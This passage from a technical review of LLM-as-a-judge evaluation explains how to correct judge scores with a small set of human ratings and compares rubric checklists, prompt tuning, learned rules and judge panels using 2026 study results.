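This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine predictions with a small set of human labels. The same formula can correct a pass rate if each pass is scored as 1 and each fail as 0.

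The precision depends mostly on the 100 human ratings. Let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, and *r* their correlation. The gap between the two scores then has a variance of

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}}^2 = \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2r\,\sigma_h\sigma_j$$

If $\sigma_h$ is 25, $\sigma_j$ is 10 and *r* is 0.57, the value reported for CA-Score, the standard deviation of the gap is about 21 points. With 100 ratings, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × 21/√100, or about 4 points, so the true average is probably between 63 and 71. The 100 human ratings alone would give a margin of about 5 points. Adding the judge's 1,000 scores narrows the margin about as much as 42 extra human ratings would.

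With a poor judge, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human ratings alone. The judge helps only if *r* is greater than $\sigma_j / (2\sigma_h)$, which is 0.2 here. Halving the margin to 2 points would take about 400 human ratings, however many plans the judge scores.

Comparing two systems requires a human-rated sample from each, because the judge may be more lenient toward one of them. If each corrected average has a margin of error of 4 points and the samples are independent, the difference between the averages has a margin of nearly 6 points, so a 5-point lead would be uncertain.

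The correction also assumes that the 100 plans are a random sample. If people rate only the plans that look suspicious, the 15-point gap may not apply to the rest. Guerdan and colleagues add that the method inherits any problem with the human ratings, such as forcing people to choose one score when several are reasonable.

### Checklists and fixed rubrics

Corrections like these adjust a judge's scores but don't make it better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no questions might help with that. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared one such checklist method, CheckEval, with asking for a single overall score. The comparison used four sets of human-scored texts and four judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models.

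The checklist agreed better with people in only 9 of the 16 combinations, and kappa rose by an average of 0.01. Agreement improved for three of the four judges on texts written from lists of facts, where each fact is easy to check, but fell for all four on essays by learners of English. This suggests that a checklist works better for finding missing recipe steps than for judging a quality such as clarity.

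Hong and colleagues' own method, RULERS, keeps the rubric from being reinterpreted for each item. It works in three stages:

1. A model converts the rubric into a detailed checklist once. A program stores the checklist with a hash, a code that reveals any later change to the text.
2. The judge marks each item on the checklist as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. Where the evidence is a quotation, a program checks that it appears in the text.
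3. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

The next table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini as quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large gaps between scores more than small ones. The third column gives results for the judge's single overall score after the same kind of conversion to the human scale.

| Texts | One overall score | One score, converted | RULERS |
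|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Texts written from facts | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS improved on the plain score by an average of 0.18 but on the converted score by only 0.11, so about 40 percent of the apparent gain came from using human ratings to adjust the scale. The gains on both kinds of essay are too large to be due to chance, but the gain on summaries could easily be.

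Even this comparison somewhat favors RULERS, because its conversion could weight scores for several qualities, while the plain judge had only one score to convert. Removing the quotation check lowered kappa by an average of 0.03, less than removing either of the other two stages. A program can't look up a quotation in a picture, so the check would transfer to T-PlanScore but not to CA-Score.

The model can write the criteria it applies, but human ratings are still needed. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that models applied their own rubrics fairly consistently but agreed less with other models and with people.

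### Examples and tuned prompts

Scored examples in the prompt mainly help weaker judges. In the teacher-hiring study, they raised the ICC between models and people by an average of 0.07, but by no more than 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) combined several remedies, including examples and a random order of the answer options. On 80 chatbot conversations, the combination raised accuracy over a bare prompt by 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each setup ran only once, so chance could explain gains of this size, and the reference labels came from a language model. Accuracy varied much more between judges. With all the remedies in place, Gemini reached 60.4 percent, GPT 51.0 percent and Llama 19.4 percent.

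A model can also rewrite the judge's prompt after seeing the judge's mistakes. Pan, Kan and colleagues did this for image judges in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using 100 to 200 human-labeled pictures per task. The table shows accuracy on new pictures for two alignment tasks, a yes-or-no decision and a rating from 1 to 7.

| Judge | Yes or no, before | Yes or no, after | 1 to 7, before | 1 to 7, after |
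|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75% | 82% | 25% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75% | 77% | 29% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 80% | 22% | 35% |

Before tuning, the prompts were one or two sentences with no rubric. The tuned prompt for the 1 to 7 scale describes every score and lists what to check, such as the subjects, their attributes and the setting. A person could have written much of this, and the study doesn't compare it with a handwritten rubric. The test sets were also small, so the 2-point gain for Llama 4 Scout amounts to about four pictures out of 200.

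The model that rewrote the prompts worked from written descriptions of the pictures, because it did poorly when given many images at once. Tuning didn't improve Llama 4 Scout's yes-or-no decisions when the descriptions came from a general request to describe each image in detail. The decisions improved only when the method also tuned that request. CA-Score's description prompt might likewise work better if it asked about details that judges often miss.

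Prompt tuning doesn't always help. Omar and colleagues tuned prompts for open models with another method, GEPA, and the judges passed the replacement test in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 19.8 percent with the standard prompt.

The rules that Kao and colleagues learned from 256 human choices between images gave clearer gains with larger judges. To find the rules, a model explains why people preferred one image over another, and a statistical procedure keeps the rules that best predict the choices. The next table shows how often each judge picked the image that people preferred, with ties counted as half right. For the learned rules, it gives the result for the better of two rule sets.

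| Judge | Separate scores, plain prompt | Separate scores, learned rules | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0% | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.9% | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 71.4% | 70.8% |

In the main result of Kao and colleagues' paper, the smallest judge's accuracy rises from 26.5 to 62.5 percent, but the lower figure counts every tie as a mistake. With the learned rules, separate scores are at least as accurate as direct comparisons, so MMPlanner's 20 candidate pictures could be ranked with 20 scores instead of 190 comparisons. The rules were chosen to predict preferences, so they don't show what score a picture deserves.

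### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces their individual errors, but judges often make the same mistakes. If *k* judges each have an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of their errors correlate at *r*, their average has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r}$$

Three independent judges would cut the error by 42 percent, but if their errors correlate at 0.6, the reduction is only 14 percent. A weak judge can also make the panel worse than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch's three judges reached 57.1 percent accuracy by majority vote, compared with 60.4 percent for Gemini alone.

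Combining prompts has also had mixed results. In Omar and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over three prompts passed in 41.3 percent of cases, compared with 37.3 percent for the best single prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that combining both models and prompts did no better than adding scored examples to one model's prompt. A panel is therefore worth the extra model calls only if it beats its best member on the human-rated sample.
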